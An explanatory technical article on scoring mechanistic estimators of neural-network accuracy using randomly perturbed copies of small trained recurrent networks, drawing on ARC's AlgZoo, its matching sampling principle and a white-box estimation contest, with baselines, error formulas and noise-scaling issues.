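# Testing interpretability and estimation methods on randomly perturbed copies of a trained network

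## Why one trained model is not enough to test a method

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a row of numbers, into an output through a long calculation. The output depends on the network's weights, the numbers it multiplies by at each step. Training starts the weights at random values and adjusts them over many examples to lower the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the correct ones. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the network gives the correct answer. A random number generator sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, and the number used to start the generator is called the random seed. Repeating the same training with a different seed produces different weights, often with about the same accuracy.

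Interpretability methods try to explain why a trained network works by finding parts that do identifiable jobs and describing how those parts fit together. Estimation methods try to deduce from the weights how the network will behave, such as how accurate it is, without running it on test inputs. Getting one trained network right is weak evidence that either kind of method works, because a method can be right by luck or because its developers adjusted it until it fit that network. An easy remedy is to make many copies of the network, add different random noise to each copy's weights, and test the method on every copy.

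Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to run the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, points out in *Returning to ARC* that anyone can find out how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems by running it, but no one can predict the rate from the way the model works. Running the model is good enough for measuring common behaviour, but impractical for rare behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating its probability by random trials would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with some three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

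### Three small networks

ARC's test cases are far smaller than GPT-5.6. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (here, weights) that ARC trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The ones it has studied longest read a sequence of *n* numbers and must give the position of the second largest. They are recurrent networks, which means that they take in one number at a time and after each one update a hidden state, a list of *d* numbers that serves as memory. For an input sequence $x_0, \ldots, x_{n-1}$ the whole calculation is:

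$$h_0 = 0$$

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hi} x_t + W^{hh} h_t), \qquad 0 \le t < n$$

$$\mathrm{logits} = W^{oh} h_n$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The logits are *n* scores, one for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. The matrix $W^{hi}$ holds *d* weights, $W^{hh}$ holds *d*² and $W^{oh}$ holds *nd*. A network therefore has 10 parameters when *d* = 2 and *n* = 2, 32 when *d* = 4 and *n* = 3, and 432 when *d* = 16 and *n* = 10. ARC calls these networks $M_{2,2}$, $M_{4,3}$ and $M_{16,10}$, and measures their accuracy on inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution.

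ARC has an unusually strict standard for understanding a trained network. It accepts an explanation only to the extent that the explanation yields a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of a quantity such as accuracy deduced from the network's weights and structure. (The sampling baseline instead runs the network on *N* random inputs and averages the results.) A mechanistic estimate can be very bad. If a network chooses among ten positions, "10%" is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy that can be made without looking at any weights. ARC therefore grades the estimates in two ways. The first considers an estimate's squared error together with the amount of computing it took. The second, surprise accounting, adds up in bits how surprising the result of each check was (finding that a weight is positive adds one bit) and how surprising the true accuracy still is after all the checks.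 ARC speaks of full understanding when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the weights.

$M_{2,2}$ passes both tests. It errs on about one input in 13,000. The difference between its two scores is piecewise linear with only a few pieces, and the researchers checked each one. They computed the accuracy to within one part in 13,000 in a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. Their surprise count was about 40 bits, plausibly as much as training had put in. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the depth of the calculation, so checking them all becomes infeasible almost immediately.

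For $M_{4,3}$, which gets 98.5% of inputs right, the researchers used approximate symmetries among the weights to reduce the number of cases. They produced two estimates that require different amounts of computation. They say these are roughly as efficient as sampling, and they think they "more-or-less" fully understand the network, though they are less sure of this than for the smaller network.

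$M_{16,10}$ has an accuracy of 95.3%, but the analysis explains only part of the network. Two of the sixteen hidden neurons form a nearly isolated circuit. One holds the largest number seen before the latest input, and the other holds the amount by which the latest input raises that maximum. Three more neurons build on these two, and some of them compute the maximum of all the inputs except one. This helps with the task because when the omitted input is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second largest. The researchers also built a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons, that computes all ten of these maxima and reaches 99%.

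But most of the remaining eleven neurons have denser connections, and most neurons of the trained network have no known counterpart in the hand-built one. Each approximation in the analysis also introduces an error, and nobody has calculated the total. ARC considers the explanation incomplete because it does not lead to an adequate estimate of the accuracy, though many interpretability papers would have presented the five neurons alone as a finding.

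### The challenge and the use of noise

The Alignment Research Center turned this failure into a public challenge to design a method that mechanistically estimates the accuracy of $M_{16,10}$ and matches random sampling in mean squared error for the same amount of computing. The Center would consider such a result for most of the larger networks in the collection a major research breakthrough.

Mean squared error is an average over networks, so measuring it takes more than one. Suppose someone guesses, without using any information about the weights, that the accuracy of $M_{16,10}$ is 95%. The true figure is 95.3%, so the squared error is 0.003², or 0.000009. Averaging over *N* random inputs has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, where *p* is the accuracy. With *p* = 0.953, it takes about 5,000 inputs to get the error that low. On this one network, the guess therefore does as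 well as sampling 5,000 inputs.

Tuning an estimator on one trained model can make it look more accurate than it is, even when the researcher doesn't intend to cheat. The accuracy of a 432-parameter network is easy to measure, so the researcher will usually know the right answer while deciding which approximations to keep. Suppose the researcher tries twenty versions of an estimate, with independent errors spread evenly between −5 and +5 percentage points. There is about an 88% chance that at least one version will be within half a point of the truth. The researcher will keep that version, and may well have a plausible argument for why its approximations were the natural ones.

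ARC notes in a footnote that an estimate for one model "could be close by chance", so a method should match sampling on average over random seeds. To use less compute in practice, ARC proposes adding noise to the weights, "enough to significantly alter the model's accuracy", and averaging the method's squared error over the resulting networks. ARC's claim that its own estimate for $M_{4,3}$ roughly matches sampling is based on this test.

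The parent model is the trained network whose weights receive the noise. A noisy copy is the parent model with one random draw of noise added to its weights, and a noisy family is all the copies made from one parent by one noise rule. The noise scale, σ, is the standard deviation of the noise added to a weight. A seed family is a set of networks with the same architecture and task, each trained separately from its own random seed.

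The test works only if the noise changes the network's accuracy. If the noise is so small that every copy still scores 95.3%, a constant guess of 95% is still as accurate as an estimate from 5,000 samples. If the copies' accuracies range from, say, 80% to 95%, any fixed guess is wrong for most of them, and an estimator has to use information from the weights to track the differences. ARC does not specify σ or how to distribute the noise over the three matrices, so anyone who takes up the challenge has to choose both.

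ARC calls averaging over training seeds "better but more expensive" than averaging over noisy copies. For anyone who wants to try it, the collection includes five more networks with the architecture of $M_{16,10}$, trained from seeds 0 to 4. Each member of a seed family requires a full training run, while a noisy copy of $M_{16,10}$ requires only 432 random numbers. ARC does not explain why seeds are better, but its analysis suggests a reason. A method may rely on a particular pair of neurons tracking the running maximum, which that pair will still roughly do in every mildly noisy copy. A network trained from another seed may use different neurons for this, or solve the task in some other way. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) reports that recurrent networks with equal performance can differ dramatically inside.

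### The matching sampling principle

The challenge is based on a conjecture that ARC calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that for any kind of network, some mechanistic estimator can estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling with the same computing budget, provided the estimator receives suitable advice. Advice is information about the parent model that is prepared before the test. It can describe structure that would take too long to find from the weights alone, but it may not be much longer than the list of weights.

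The Alignment Research Center states the requirement on accuracy as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2 \, \mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right]$$

Here $M_\theta$ is the network with weights θ, *x* is a random input, *G* is the estimator, π is the advice and ε is a tolerance. The left side is the estimator's mean squared error. The right side is the mean squared error of sampling with 1/ε² random inputs, and the estimator may take only about as long as running the network on those inputs. At ε = 0.01, it must be as accurate as sampling 10,000 inputs, in roughly the time needed to run the network on them.

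The remaining letter, *c*, stands for the context, a second input that ARC gave the network to close a loophole. In ARC's first attempt at the statement, the network had only the input *x*, so there was a single number to estimate. The advice could satisfy the conjecture by containing that number, which the estimator would copy out without error and without computing anything. The revised statement requires a good estimate of the average output for a *random* context. A context of a hundred bits has 2^100 possible values, too many for advice of the permitted length to list an answer for each, so some of the advice has to describe how the network works.

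Noisy copies fit this scheme. Let *c* stand for the random draw of noise, and let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be 1 if the parent model with that noise added answers *x* correctly and 0 otherwise. The left side of the formula is then the mean squared error over the noisy family. The estimator may have any amount of advice about the parent, including the parent's exact accuracy, but it must still estimate the effect of each draw of noise. ARC similarly treats the full set of weights as the context for networks whose weights are entirely random. The formal counterpart for seed families is a version of the principle that ARC calls "train and explain". In this version, a second algorithm runs alongside training, within the same order of computing time, and writes the advice as the weights develop. The error is an average over random seeds as well as contexts.

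Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, set out to estimate from a small network's weights how well it picks the largest of several whole numbers. Wu found it confusing to distinguish the estimator from the advice, meaning the argument it used about this particular network, and treated them as one object. This is a reasonable way to start, but while the two are combined, we can't tell how much of a good answer comes from a general procedure and how much from facts about one set of weights.

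The Alignment Research Center gives an intuition for the principle using a circuit of logic gates. A naive calculation puts the circuit's average output at 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a gap too large to be chance. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect it. One possible cause is that several gates share inputs, which makes them agree more often than the naive calculation assumes. In that case, the advice can point out the shared inputs. Another is that only the first ten input bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1. The advice can then identify the ten bits, and the estimator can use its time to check the combinations. If it has time for only 512 of them, it will do just slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle requires the estimator to match sampling rather than beat it.

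The argument assumes that every such gap has a short explanation, a mathematical claim that nobody has proved. Christiano thinks it very likely that explanations exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is not much harder than training the network was. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, Michael Winer concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem whose solution requires advice about structure.

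The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC explains it by example. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but a hundred runs, out of 2^*n* possible inputs, all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator must output 100/2^*n*, counting the checked cases without assuming anything about the others, unless its advice supplies a reason why they should be alike. Winer adds that the cases to check can be chosen at random, but the rule forbids inferring the unchecked cases from the checked ones.

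ARC spent about half of 2026 looking for a formal property that could replace the word "mechanistic". In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by a margin equivalent to a logarithmic speed-up. Researchers could then have searched for estimators with that margin and left much of the search to AI systems. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which ARC verified in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which is a weaker claim. Hilton and colleagues also note that quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which choose their sample inputs in an evenly spread pattern, often beat random sampling by the same kind of margin, though they are not mechanistic. A low error over randomly perturbed copies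 of a network therefore cannot establish that a method derives its estimates by analyzing the weights, so researchers also have to examine how the method works.

### Attempts up to December 2026

Two readers discussed the 432-parameter network in the comments under *AlgZoo*. One found that a simple formula describes the activity of four of its neurons. The formula combines the largest and second-largest numbers so far, in proportions that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. It accounts for 99.2% of the variance, but closer to 95% on some subsets of the data. The reader acknowledged that this was far from an explanation by ARC's standards, with only a partial account of how the weights produce the pattern and most of the other neurons still unexamined.

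The second reader found that setting every input except the two largest to zero raised the accuracy to 100%. Disabling almost any neuron hurt it badly, so few of the network's parts seem to be unused. The reader described the hidden state as moving along a spiral as the sequence goes on, with its angle encoding a position. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, separates sequences in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second largest does. Someone replied to ask whether the reader could turn the argument into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader gave a partial derivation, in which the steps after the later of the two large inputs reduce to a single matrix for each pair of positions, once the active neurons at each step are known. These matrices behave quite differently depending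 on which of the two inputs comes first.

Neither effort produced an accuracy estimate, so there was nothing to score on noisy copies. A good fit is not enough to estimate accuracy. A formula that captures 99.2% of the variance in four neurons doesn't show how often the remaining 0.8% causes a wrong answer, and the network is wrong on only 4.7% of inputs. No one appears to have announced a solution to the challenge since.

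ARC has approached the problem through untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies MLPs, plain layered networks without recurrence, whose weights are random. When these networks are wide, tracking how each layer changes the statistics of its input gives a better estimate of the average output than sampling does, without running the network. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares this to the base case of a proof by induction, with training as the inductive step, and expects that step to be much harder.

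The method also breaks down as networks get deeper, and in June the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a contest to improve on it, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. Contestants get random networks with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the score is the mean squared error over many of them. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) explains that the contest leaves out trained networks because good estimation methods for them are hard to design "even for tiny models". The organisers can also draw as many random networks as they like, so no entry can do well by fitting just one of them. Every new trained network requires another training run, which noisy copies are meant to avoid.

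## Scoring an estimator on noisy copies

A test on noisy copies has six steps:

1. Fix the noise rule, meaning the noise scale σ and the distribution of the noise over the weights.
2. Draw *n* noisy copies of the parent model.
3. Measure the true accuracy of each copy by running it on a very large number of random inputs.
4. Run the estimator on each copy's weights, within a computing budget and with whatever advice about the parent the test allows.
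5. Average the squared gap between the estimate and the true accuracy over all the copies.
6. Compare this mean squared error (MSE) with that of sampling at the same cost.

Researchers should finish the estimator and its advice before they draw the copies for the final score, because they can tune a method to a family of noisy copies just as they can to one network. AIcrowd, which hosts ARC's contest on random networks, deals with this by ranking the final entries on fresh networks generated from a private random seed. If two entries score too close to rank, it generates more networks.

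Wu roughly followed the first five steps on a small transformer that picks the largest of ten whole numbers between 1 and 64. Wu made 100 copies by adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to every parameter, and measured each copy on 10,000 inputs. The quantity to estimate was soft accuracy, the average probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. For the parent, the estimate was 0.99992 and the true value was 0.99990. On the copies, the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average, more than a thousand times the error on the parent. The close match on the parent was weak evidence for the estimator, since a blind guess of 100% would have missed by only 0.01 points.

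Wu was not worried about having picked a method that just happened to look good, because the estimator has few adjustable parts and its performance had not guided any changes to it. One of those parts is the number of bins used to represent each probability distribution. Wu normally used ten and found that more bins consistently gave lower estimates. Someone could therefore add bins until the estimator no longer overestimated on these 100 copies, but would then need to test it on new copies to find out whether it had improved.

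Wu did not publish an MSE or a comparison with sampling, but the average error gives a lower bound on the MSE. If the estimates are 0.025 too high on average, the MSE is at least 0.025², or 0.000625. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so sampling 400 inputs has an MSE of at most 0.25/400, which is also 0.000625. The estimator took about three seconds per network, and an ordinary computer can run a network this small on 400 inputs much faster.

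### Sampling and the constant guess

ARC has published no baselines for this kind of test, so the formulas and figures below are original calculations from the definitions. The accuracies used for the copies are illustrative.

On a copy with accuracy *p*, sampling *N* inputs has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. Let *m* be the mean of the accuracies across the noisy family and *s* their standard deviation. The average of *p*² is then *m*² + *s*², and the MSE of sampling over the whole family is:

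$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{N} = \frac{m(1-m)-s^2}{N}$$

This means that nobody has to run the sampling baseline. The true accuracies from step 3 are enough to calculate it for any *N*.

A constant guess of *m* has an MSE of *s*². It beats sampling whenever

$$N < \frac{m(1-m)-s^2}{s^2}$$

Suppose the copies have a mean accuracy of 90% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The right side is then 0.0891/0.0009, so the constant guess is more accurate than sampling with up to about 99 inputs. Milder noise raises this threshold. If the mean stays near the 95.3% of $M_{16,10}$, the threshold is about 450 inputs when *s* is 0.01 and about 1,800 when *s* is 0.005. In the last case, an estimator could match sampling with 1,000 inputs and still be less accurate than the constant guess.

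Noise helps test an estimator only if it makes accuracy vary between copies. If it only lowers the average accuracy, a constant guess can be lowered to match. In a large network, accuracy may vary little between copies because the effects of many independent weight changes tend to average out.

The choice of constant also matters. If the copies average 90% with *s* = 0.03, guessing the parent's accuracy of 95.3% for every copy gives an MSE of 0.053² + 0.03², or about 0.0037. Sampling does better from about 24 inputs. An estimator that beats this guess may still lose to a guess of 90%, so the baseline should be the family's own mean, measured on a separate set of copies. Zero is a similarly weak baseline in ARC's contest. WhestBench's *Scoring Model*, part of the contest's documentation, gives an MSE of about 0.83 for answering zero everywhere and about 0.60 for returning random values.

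For rare events, a constant estimate can be very hard to beat. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* points out that once an event's probability *p* drops below 1/*N*, sampling *N* inputs is worse than guessing zero, because sampling has a squared error of about *p*/*N* and the guess has one of *p*². A test on rare failures needs either copies whose failure rates vary widely or a budget large enough for the samples to include some failures.

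### A linear prediction from the noise

The constant guess makes no use of the noise. A stronger trivial baseline predicts a copy's accuracy as a linear function of the noise in its weights. If $\delta_i$ is the noise added to weight *i* of the 432-parameter network, the prediction is:

$$\hat{p} = a + \sum_{i=1}^{432} b_i \delta_i$$

The researcher can find *a* and the slopes $b_i$ by ordinary regression on copies whose accuracy is already known. If the prediction explains a share *R*² of the variance in accuracy among new copies, its MSE is (1 − *R*²)*s*², and it beats sampling up to:

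$$N = \frac{m(1-m)-s^2}{(1-R^2)\,s^2}$$

At *R*² = 0.9, this crossing point is ten times that of the constant guess. With *m* = 0.90 and *s* = 0.03, it rises from 99 inputs to 990, and with *m* = 0.953 and *s* = 0.01, from about 450 to about 4,500.

The linear formula needs only 433 numbers, so it fits within the length limit for the advice. Evaluating it takes 432 multiplications, less than a sixth as many as one run of the network. But it doesn't explain anything about how the network finds the second-largest number.

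ARC's random context rules out advice that lists the answers. But if accuracy changes smoothly with the weights, a formula fitted to a few thousand draws of noise can still predict accuracy on other draws.

Nobody appears to have measured how much of the variance a linear formula explains for $M_{16,10}$. Most smooth functions are close to linear over a small enough range, except near a peak. If the parent's weights exactly maximised accuracy, a small change in any direction would lower it, and all the slopes would be zero. But the Alignment Research Center notes that it trained the network to minimise a related loss, with a small penalty on large weights, rather than to maximise accuracy itself, so the slopes may be far from zero.

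If they are close to zero, the natural next step is a quadratic formula. A complete one has 93,528 further coefficients, about 216 for every weight, which would be hard to fit within a limit on the length of the advice. But the accuracy may depend mainly on a few combinations of weights, and describing each takes only 433 more numbers. A short quadratic formula could then do what the linear one does in the case above.

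### Ruling out the linear prediction

One way to exclude the formula is to test at a larger budget, because its error stays at (1 − *R*²)*s*² however much computing it uses, while sampling keeps improving. In the example with *R*² = 0.9, sampling 10,000 inputs is ten times as accurate as the formula. The matching sampling principle requires an estimator to match sampling at every level of precision, so a test should cover several budgets, including some well beyond the point where sampling overtakes the formula.

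A hybrid estimator can still combine the linear prediction with the result of running the copy on *N* inputs, using a weighted average. If *N*\* is the prediction's crossing point, the best weighting gives an MSE that is *N*/(*N* + *N*\*) times that of sampling alone. With *N*\* = 990, the hybrid has half of sampling's MSE at 990 inputs and 91% of it at 10,000. It has a lower MSE than sampling at every budget, though only slightly lower at large ones. It would not meet the stricter target of a logarithmic speed-up, which Hilton and colleagues investigated, but that target is not always attainable.

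The Alignment Research Center (ARC) excludes the hybrid by requiring estimators to be mechanistic. Its usual definition forbids inferring unseen behaviour from observed behaviour for "any object", including parts of the network and quantities derived from it. Regression on measured copies breaks this rule because it predicts the accuracy of unseen copies from the accuracy of measured ones. The same formula would be acceptable if someone deduced the 433 numbers from the parent's weights, and that deduction would be a real result about the network. Both methods would get the same test scores, so a researcher has to disclose where the numbers came from.

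The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also suggests quickly checking whether a method avoids random sampling, though it warns that this test is not entirely correct. The linear formula passes because all the sampling took place before the test. An entry to ARC's contest also passes, since its finished estimator makes no random draws. *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* (2026) describes training this estimator, a neural network, to predict the average activations of other networks, using 500,000 random networks whose averages had come from sampling. Its MSE was 4.8 times lower than that of the analytic method it builds on, though the contestant concludes that sampling still performs better at the contest's size.

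While preparing the write-up, the contestant deleted the learned component that the whole design was built around, and the predictions changed only in the fifth significant figure. About ninety experiments had gone into the component, and it used 61% of the estimator's compute. The contestant could not tell from the score how little it contributed, so removing parts of an estimator one at a time is a useful addition to any test of this kind.

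A tester could also change the question. The Alignment Research Center argues that an estimator built on an understanding of a network's structure should estimate all sorts of quantities about it at least as well as sampling, provided nobody picks the quantities to defeat it. After fixing the advice, a tester could ask for the accuracy on sequences whose largest number comes first, or for how often the network answers "position 7". The linear formula would need new coefficients for each of these. It would also fail on networks from other training seeds, because its slopes apply only to particular weights of one parent.

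All these measures are worth taking, but the simplest is to fit the linear formula and publish its score next to the estimator's. The regression must use different copies from the test, because its 433 free parameters can fit up to 433 copies perfectly even if they predict nothing about other copies. If an estimator beats sampling but not the formula, there is no evidence yet that it does anything a regression can't.

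### How many copies, and how many inputs

The MSE from *n* copies is itself an estimate, with a relative uncertainty of about √(2/*n*) if the method's errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. This is 14% with 100 copies, 10% with 200 and 5% with 800. A hundred copies are therefore enough to tell whether a method is twice as good as sampling, but not whether it is 10% better.

Scoring takes many more copies when the errors have heavy tails. The general formula replaces the 2 with κ − 1, where κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the error divided by the square of the average squared error. For a normal distribution, κ is 3. If a few copies produce very large errors and κ is 21, reducing the uncertainty to 10% takes 2,000 copies.

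Heavy-tailed errors are a problem in ARC's contest. In a reply to *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, another participant compared an analytic method with sampling on random networks of many sizes and found that average errors were unstable when there were few networks. Sampling's largest error on any network was 10 times its median error at 24 layers and 22 times at 48 layers, so the participant switched to medians. For networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, the analytic method's median error was 1.04 times that of sampling, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.38, so the comparison did not settle which was better.

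Medians are steadier than means, but they don't show how badly a method does on its worst networks. The matching sampling principle concerns the mean, and an occasional huge error is the main worry for someone estimating the risk of a catastrophe. It seems better to draw more copies, which takes little compute, and to publish the individual errors along with the mean.

Each copy's reference accuracy also has an error, because it is measured on *R* random inputs. This adds, on average, *p*(1 − *p*)/*R* to the squared error of every estimator. If *R* were equal to the *N* of the sampling baseline, a perfect estimator would appear to do no better than sampling. With *R* = 100*N*, the extra error is 1% of sampling's, small enough for judging whether a method matches sampling. But it adds 10% to the apparent MSE of a method whose true MSE is a tenth of sampling's. The tester can estimate the extra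 error and subtract it, or use more reference inputs. These inputs should be separate from any that the estimator uses.

By this standard, Wu's 10,000 inputs were plenty for detecting an average error of 2.5 points, but too few to compare an estimator with sampling at a budget of several thousand inputs. For its study of random MLPs, ARC used 2^34 inputs, about 17 billion, which is far more than any method's budget. WhestBench's *How Ground Truth Is Generated* gives a figure of one billion inputs for the official contest networks, at which even a perfect estimator would show an error of about 2 × 10^−10. The default for quick tests on a contestant's own computer is 2.56 million inputs, which raises that error to about 7 × 10^−8.

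Good references for $M_{16,10}$ take little compute. One run takes 2,880 multiplications (272 for each of the ten inputs and 160 for the final scores) and about as many additions, for a total of roughly 5,800 operations. Measuring 200 copies on a million inputs each takes about 1.2 × 10^12 operations. Contestants in the second phase of ARC's contest could use nearly twice as many operations on a single network, according to AIcrowd's announcement, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

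### Counting the computing

The natural unit of compute is one run of the network. If an estimator needs 5.8 million operations for each copy of $M_{16,10}$, it should be compared with sampling on 1,000 inputs. To match sampling on copies with *m* = 0.90 and *s* = 0.03, it needs an MSE of 0.000089 or less, a typical error of just under one percentage point. ARC's formal statement of the principle ignores constant factors in running time, but a test on a particular network has to count them, because an estimator that takes three times as long needs a third of the MSE to match sampling.

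WhestBench lists the errors and compute use of the contest's example methods on networks with eight layers of 256 neurons, where one run takes about a million operations and the variance of an output is about 0.18. Mean propagation tracks each neuron's mean and variance from layer to layer, treating the neurons as independent. Covariance propagation also tracks how pairs of neurons vary together. To make the errors easier to interpret, we can again divide the output variance by a method's MSE, which gives the number of runs that sampling would need for the same accuracy.

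| Method | MSE | Cost in runs | Runs of sampling for the same MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.83 | almost none | fewer than 1 |
| Random values | 0.60 | almost none | fewer than 1 |
| Mean propagation | 0.00075 | about 3 | about 240 |
| Covariance propagation | 0.000037 | about 400 | about 4,900 |

Mean propagation is thus about 90 times as efficient as sampling, and covariance propagation is about 12 times as efficient. WhestBench's *Problem Setup* puts the advantage of mean propagation at about 10,000-fold, but this assumes that mean propagation is as accurate as 10,000 runs, which the measured errors don't support.

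The contest multiplies the MSE by the share of the compute budget that the estimator used. For sampling, this product is the same at every *N*, since doubling the number of inputs halves the MSE and doubles the compute. Any method with a lower product is more efficient than sampling. But a constant guess uses almost no compute, so its product is close to zero however wrong it is. WhestBench therefore counts any share below a tenth as a tenth. On noisy copies, it is simpler to plot MSE against compute and include the constant guess and the linear prediction.

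Counting operations is difficult. In the contest's first phase, a program counted the operations in approved functions and converted the time spent on everything else into operations, at 10^11 per second. In *Recommendation* (2026), a participant explained that modern processors work faster than this, so entrants could lower their totals by moving arithmetic into code that the program didn't count. In some top entries, counted operations made up less than a thousandth of the total. Identical submissions also got different scores depending on how busy the grading machines were. For the second phase, AIcrowd banned all calculation outside the counter and allowed 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping. The Alignment Research Center had warned from the start that the counter was "definitely hackable", for instance by changing the counts held in memory.

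Operation counts may not reflect how long a method takes to run. In ARC's random-MLP study, a small fraction of the estimator's operations took up most of the running time. ARC thinks better code would fix this, and reported both operation counts and running time.

A researcher may do the work on the parent once and use it for every copy, so whether an estimator beats sampling for the same compute depends on how many test copies the tester chooses. Suppose fitting the linear formula takes 2,000 copies with 10,000 runs each, or 20 million runs. Spread over 200 test copies, that is 100,000 runs per copy, and sampling with that many runs would be far more accurate than the formula. Spread over a million test copies, it is only 20 runs per copy, and the formula would be far more accurate than sampling.

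ARC's main version of the matching sampling principle limits only the length of the advice, so the 20 million runs would not count. The "train and explain" version also limits the time spent preparing the advice. The contest's rules are closer to the more lenient main version. AIcrowd allows entrants to submit precomputed tables and trained weights, and the 500,000 networks used to produce the learned estimator did not count towards its budget.

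An estimator has to repeat any computation that depends on a copy's own weights for each copy. Wu's estimator, for example, begins by multiplying several of the network's matrices together. Wu calls this step precomputation, which is fair for a single network, but the noise changes every matrix. A tester should therefore include the multiplications in the compute per copy, and report the compute for any one-off work separately so that readers can divide it by the number of copies they have in mind.

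## Choosing how noise is spread over the weights

Wu added the same amount of noise to every weight. This is the simplest rule, but noise that barely affects a large weight can reverse the sign of a small one. Most noise rules have the form

$$\tilde{w}_i = w_i + \sigma_i z_i$$

where $w_i$ is a weight of the parent model, $z_i$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and $\sigma_i$ is the noise scale for that weight. Wu's rule sets every $\sigma_i$ to 0.1. Other rules make $\sigma_i$ depend on the size of the weight, or on the neuron or layer it belongs to. A more elaborate kind coordinates the noise across weights so that the loss hardly changes.

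### One function, two noisy families

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant. We can therefore multiply all of a neuron's incoming weights by a constant and divide all its outgoing weights by it, and the network will still compute exactly the same function. In ARC's recurrent networks, each hidden neuron *i* can have its own constant $k_i$:

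$$W^{hi}_i \to k_i W^{hi}_i, \qquad W^{hh}_{ij} \to \frac{k_i}{k_j} W^{hh}_{ij}, \qquad W^{oh}_{mi} \to \frac{1}{k_i} W^{oh}_{mi}$$

Here $W^{hh}_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. A neuron's connection to itself stays fixed because it is both an incoming and an outgoing weight, so the two factors cancel. The Alignment Research Center used this rescaling to turn the input weights of $M_{2,2}$ into +1 and −1 before analysing it.

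If a neuron's input and output weights are both 1, noise with σ = 0.1 is 10% of each weight. If we first rescale the neuron by *k* = 10, the input weight becomes 10 and the output weight 0.1, so the same noise is 1% of one and 100% of the other. The strength of the path through the neuron is the product of the two weights, which is 1 in both versions before noise is added. Across noisy copies, its standard deviation is 0.14 in the first version and 1.0 in the second, and the output weight has the wrong sign in about 16% of the second version's copies. An estimator could therefore do well on one set of copies and badly on the other, although the two original networks compute the same function.

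Training partly determines how the neurons are scaled. Rescaling doesn't affect the loss, so if ARC's small penalty on large weights applies to the sum of their squares, a network that has fully minimised the loss plus the penalty has the smallest sum that rescaling can achieve. At that point, the sum of the squares of each neuron's incoming weights equals that of its outgoing weights, excluding the self-connection. But the penalty may have been too weak to bring the weights all the way to this balance, and rescaling the neurons to make the network easier to read will move the weights away from it.

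### Sharpness and the rescaling objection

Researchers ran into the same problem when they studied sharpness, which is how much a network's loss rises when its weights move by a small amount. Many of them hoped that it would predict how well a network performs on new data. There are two main versions:

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_\delta[L(w+\delta)] - L(w), \qquad S_{\text{max}} = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L(w+\delta) - L(w)$$

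Average-case sharpness is the mean rise in the loss *L* over a family of noisy copies of the network, each made by adding a random change δ to the list of all its weights, *w*. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise that any δ of length ρ or less can cause. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) gives more general definitions, in which each weight can have its own noise scale.

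A good score on randomly perturbed copies is weak evidence about the worst case, or about a copy that someone has altered deliberately. Equal noise on 432 weights moves the network a distance of about 21σ, but on average only 1/432 of the squared distance lies along any one direction, including the most damaging one. Random and worst-case changes also have different effects in training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) found in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that image classifiers did substantially better on new images when trained to withstand the worst small change to their weights, computed separately for each batch of 128 examples. Training with random changes gave only a marginal improvement.

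Dinh and colleagues raised the rescaling objection in 2017. Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain that rescaling a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can greatly change a network's sharpness without changing its function. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) want to certify the quality of models whose developers may be dishonest. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, they warn that a developer could use rescaling to make a sharp minimum look flat. Someone testing an estimator could similarly rescale the parent to make the test easier or harder without changing σ.

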